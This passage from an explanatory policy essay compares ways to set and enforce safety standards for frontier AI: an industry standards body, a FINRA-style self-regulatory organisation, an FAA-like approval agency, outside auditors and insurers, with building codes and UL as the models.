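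The companies then went ahead on their own. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, "without government oversight". The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The reports did not specify any enforcement powers.

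Despite its name, the authority would have no legal power over a developer that refused to join. A state could change the authority's standards when adopting them, but it would probably be the first public body to vote on the text.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It calls for companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, prevent them from hacking into other systems, and accept independent audits. An independent board-level committee would review internal reports on these controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding".

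*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the Joint Commitment as a positive step in many ways, though the document leaves questions open. It does at least commit Meta and xAI, which were not among the three companies planning the Standards Authority, to the principle of outside audits. State law could make part of the commitment enforceable. If a large developer promised an audit in its published safety framework, California's SB 53 would require it to keep that promise.

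The board committee may be less useful. Duball describes a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A committee that relies on internal reports could easily miss warnings that executives had dismissed.

### Regulation by a supervised industry body

The main alternative to adoption by reference is the self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. Congress has used this model for stockbroking, futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing. Companies have to join, and the industry funds the organisation. A rule has the force of law once the agency approves it.

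Suppose researchers conclude that outside testers need twenty working days with a model instead of ten. Under adoption by reference, each state could make that change itself or wait for a new edition of the code. Under an SRO, the organisation's staff would draft the rule, its board would approve it and a federal agency would review it. The rule would then bind every frontier developer in the country. Congress would have voted only on the statute that created the SRO, and no legislature would adopt or amend the rule.

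This would be faster than waiting for fifty states, and developers would not face conflicting amendments. But states would lose the chance to reconsider each rule, which could help or hurt safety. Opponents of the model code's sprinkler requirement could fight it again in every state, whereas AI developers that lost a vote inside an SRO would have far fewer places to fight the rule again. If the SRO wrote a weak rule, though, no state could strengthen it unless Congress left room for stricter state laws.

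Thomas has published the most detailed design for an AI self-regulatory organization (SRO). Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on its board by two or three seats. FINRA reports a similar split on its own board, with 12 public and 10 industry seats. Developers would jointly elect the industry governors, so no company could count on a seat once membership had grown. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas thinks this would leave the SRO less exposed to political pressure than an agency, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

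A new independent governor would need majority support from the industry governors as well as from the independent ones. Thomas justifies this by saying that the industry has to respect the people who regulate it. But the rule would give developers a veto over new independent governors. If the board had ten industry governors, any five could block a candidate they thought too strict. Builders have no comparable power over whom a city appoints as its building official.

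The supervising agency would have to approve every rule, which should satisfy the courts' objection to private lawmaking. It could also request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write one itself if the SRO's response was inadequate. Thomas expects that without that threat, the SRO would write only the minimum the statute required.

The SRO's examiners would audit developers' work, from selecting training data to monitoring models after release. A model would have to pass safety tests before anyone deployed it, even inside the company. The SRO would handle lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the agency concentrated on large fines and suspensions. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court.

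Thomas would pay for all this with a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. No developer could then threaten to withdraw its contribution. The statute would also set a minimum and a maximum for the levy, so lobbyists could not easily leave the SRO short of money.

The budget would have to be large. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so a technical staff of 100 would cost around $100 million annually. Congress could in theory let an ordinary agency pay such salaries, but Thomas points out that it doesn't do so in practice, which is probably the best argument for an SRO.

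Thomas would build the supervising agency around CAISI's model-testing staff because the SEC, despite its long experience with SROs, lacks the expertise to judge cyber and biological threats. This would take a new statute. In the meantime, he suggests the president could sponsor a voluntary version under the Defense Production Act, which would protect the companies from antitrust claims. The president could also favour members in federal purchasing.

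### What FINRA's record suggests

In 1996, the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market adequately, and that trading firms had gained undue influence over its regulatory work. The resulting order required more independent and public representation. On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026).

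FINRA reasonably argues that giving up Nasdaq in 2006 removed its main conflict of interest, and that professional staff control enforcement decisions. But if the SEC agrees, the organisation on which Hassabis and Thomas modelled their proposals will no longer have the public majority they both want. Congress could reduce this risk for AI by requiring a public majority by statute, so that the SRO could not remove it even with an agency's permission.

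Critics also say that FINRA is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply properly. FINRA can also label high-risk firms as "restricted". According to an analysis Kahn cites, it labelled no firms in the first year, while SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label. SLCG has some interest in finding bad brokers because it advises law firms that bring securities cases, but the gap between its count and FINRA's is large.

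Thomas replies that an AI SRO would have reasons to be stricter. The statute would require it to enforce its rules, and the agency could punish it for neglect or act against a developer directly. He also expects developers to want their rivals inspected, because every rule costs some companies more than others. That rivalry would help when developers disagree about a rule, but much less if all of them found the same safety test expensive, because nobody in the industry would then have a reason to complain.

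Smaller companies worry instead that the leading developers will write rules that suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. In response to this worry, Thomas would let the agency decide which companies count as frontier developers and would include start-ups in the elections for the board. But Cohere would still have no vote because it is a foreign company.

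Some critics would accept such a body with changes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants a precise plan for moving from voluntary to mandatory tests, and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the former officials Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that an independent majority on the board is enough. They compare industry funding to the way bond issuers paid credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis.

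The proposed solution is to separate writing the standards from testing for compliance. Only neutral funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would conduct the tests. Governments and charities could probably afford to fund the drafting, since it costs much less than testing frontier models. This separation would also give states a better text to adopt.

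Nguyen and colleagues raise a security problem that FINRA has never had. A body with early access to every leading company's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be dangerous if they leaked. They suggest publishing simple ratings, giving each developer its detailed results in confidence, and classifying the details of dangerous capabilities. State legislators would then have to judge a standard without seeing some of the evidence behind it.

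### An agency that could block a release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for an agency similar to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block unsafe models. The FAA must approve the design of a new airliner before airlines can fly passengers in it. A frontier developer would similarly need government approval before releasing a model.

Such an agency could still adopt a dated edition of a private AI code by reference, amend it, and refuse to approve models that did not comply. Amodei's proposal is mainly about who decides whether a model is released, so it doesn't rule out a private body writing the technical rules.

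However, an agency might not have enough experts of its own. The FAA relied on Boeing employees for much of the certification work on the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed. An AI agency that paid ordinary government salaries could become just as dependent on AI companies.

| Plan | Who approves the text | What makes it binding | Can anyone block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building code | Mostly government officials, at the ICC | A state or city adopts it | Yes, the building department can refuse a certificate |
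| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not announced, but with no government oversight | Nothing, unless a government adopts it | Not announced |
| Thomas's SRO | A board with an independent majority, then a federal agency | The agency's approval | Yes, a model must pass the SRO's tests |
| Amodei's agency | Presumably the agency | Federal law | Yes, the agency |

### Building inspectors, laboratories and AI auditors

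Any of these plans would need people to check that developers comply. Building regulation divides this work between inspectors and laboratories. An inspector cannot test the insulation on every cable, so a laboratory tests the product beforehand and the inspector looks for its mark. One of the best-known laboratories is Underwriters Laboratories (UL). According to Trout and colleagues, insurers founded it in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Insurers had good reason to want accurate tests because they paid when buildings burned down.

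| | Building inspector | UL | AI auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The law requires the builder to leave work exposed for inspection | The manufacturer submits samples and allows visits to its factory | The developer usually decides what to share |
| Skill | Inspectors apply a published code, and some states certify them | Engineers follow detailed test standards | Few people are qualified, and they disagree about methods |
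| Who pays | Usually the local government, often from permit fees | The manufacturer | Often the developer, in money or free use of its models |
| What they can stop | Construction and occupancy | Use of the UL mark, which many buyers and some codes require | Usually nothing |

UL does useful work even though the companies whose products it tests pay for the testing. It has thousands of customers, so it can risk losing one that dislikes a result. It also applies published tests, which another laboratory can repeat. An auditor of frontier AI may have only five or six possible clients, and without an agreed test it is much harder to show that a lenient auditor was wrong.

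Access may be the biggest difference between checking AI models and inspecting buildings. A developer typically gives outsiders access under a confidentiality agreement, one release at a time, and can refuse it for the next model. Nguyen and colleagues propose a single agreement covering both access and several years of funding, so that a company could not quietly end either one. A state that adopts the code could go further and require access by law, as it does for building sites.

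### What an audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of a proper AI audit. It calls for outside experts to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks would require secure access to non-public information. Depending on the audit, this could include the model's internal workings, training records, and interviews with staff.

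The audit would cover the whole company because testing a finished model can miss important risks. For example, a model might refuse to help hackers in every test, but if the company stored its weights on a poorly protected server, a thief could copy the model and remove its safeguards. The paper therefore lists theft as a risk, along with misuse, unintended behaviour by the model and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

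Brundage and colleagues describe four assurance levels, which indicate how much trust an audit deserves. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, they see more for themselves and look at risks across the organisation. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

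This seriously limits how much a legislature can rely on audits. An auditor at the first level can catch a careless company, but a dishonest company might withhold its worst test results without the auditor noticing. This is less of a problem for building inspectors because a builder cannot easily hide a missing wall.

Audits also go out of date much faster than building inspections. They can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. The paper proposes that a finding lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would review governance periodically, re-examine a system after a major release or incident, and use automated tools to monitor whatever changes quickly. A state code could copy this by making a certificate expire whenever the developer makes a listed change.

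Some evidence suggests that outside testing helps. Government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and the developers fixed them. But those developers had volunteered for the tests, so the results are little evidence of how a company would react to an auditor it was trying to keep out. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, which would probably gain from more demand for audits.

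The paper focuses on models whose weights stay private, and only part of it applies to open-weight models. It also acknowledges that auditors need meaningful standards to audit against, which an AI code could supply.

### Choosing the auditors

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want every frontier developer to admit several evaluation organisations and let them keep full editorial control over their own reports. They also think an AI company should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings.

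The condition about other business addresses a familiar conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001, earned more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit. An AI auditor that also sold security software to a developer would have a similar reason to avoid offending that developer.

These conditions would not stop a developer from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues would make this harder with standard contract terms, and would require a waiting period before anyone moves between jobs at an AI company and an auditor. A state could also choose the auditor and bill the developer.

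Somebody would still have to decide who is qualified to audit. The paper recommends an "auditor of auditors" similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse to oversee accounting firms. The new body would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards.

American law has not settled who would write an AI code or who would check compliance. California has until 2028 to write its criteria for auditors, and Illinois's audit law refers only to "generally accepted" standards.

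The Standards Authority for Frontier AI could fill that gap. If it published the only widely used standard for AI audits and certified the people who applied it, courts and regulators might treat that standard as the generally accepted one. The companies facing audits in Illinois would then have shaped the audit rules, even though the state had never adopted them. Illinois could avoid this by having a public agency choose a standard and amend it where necessary.

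### Whether insurers could do it again

Insurers could help enforce an AI standard even before a state adopted it. Trout and colleagues want insurers to consider audit reports when deciding whom to cover, and perhaps to refuse companies that fall below a recognised standard.

So far, insurers mostly cover AI agents unintentionally, through general policies that do not mention them. In one survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, almost half of the underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. But in another, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. If the second survey is right, many insurers are charging too little for a risk they have not examined.

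Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. This protects the insurers, but their customers get no safety advice and anyone the AI harms gets no payout from the policy. The insurers' caution is understandable because three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so one flaw could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. House fires usually happen one at a time, which made electrical risk much easier for UL's founders to insure.

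An insurer that refuses a policy cannot keep a model off the market. A state could give auditors that power by requiring a favourable report before its regulator issues the certificate a model needs for release. Delaying a major model might cost its developer hundreds of millions of dollars, so the auditor would come under far more pressure than one whose report is only published online. The state would therefore have much more reason to choose the auditor itself.
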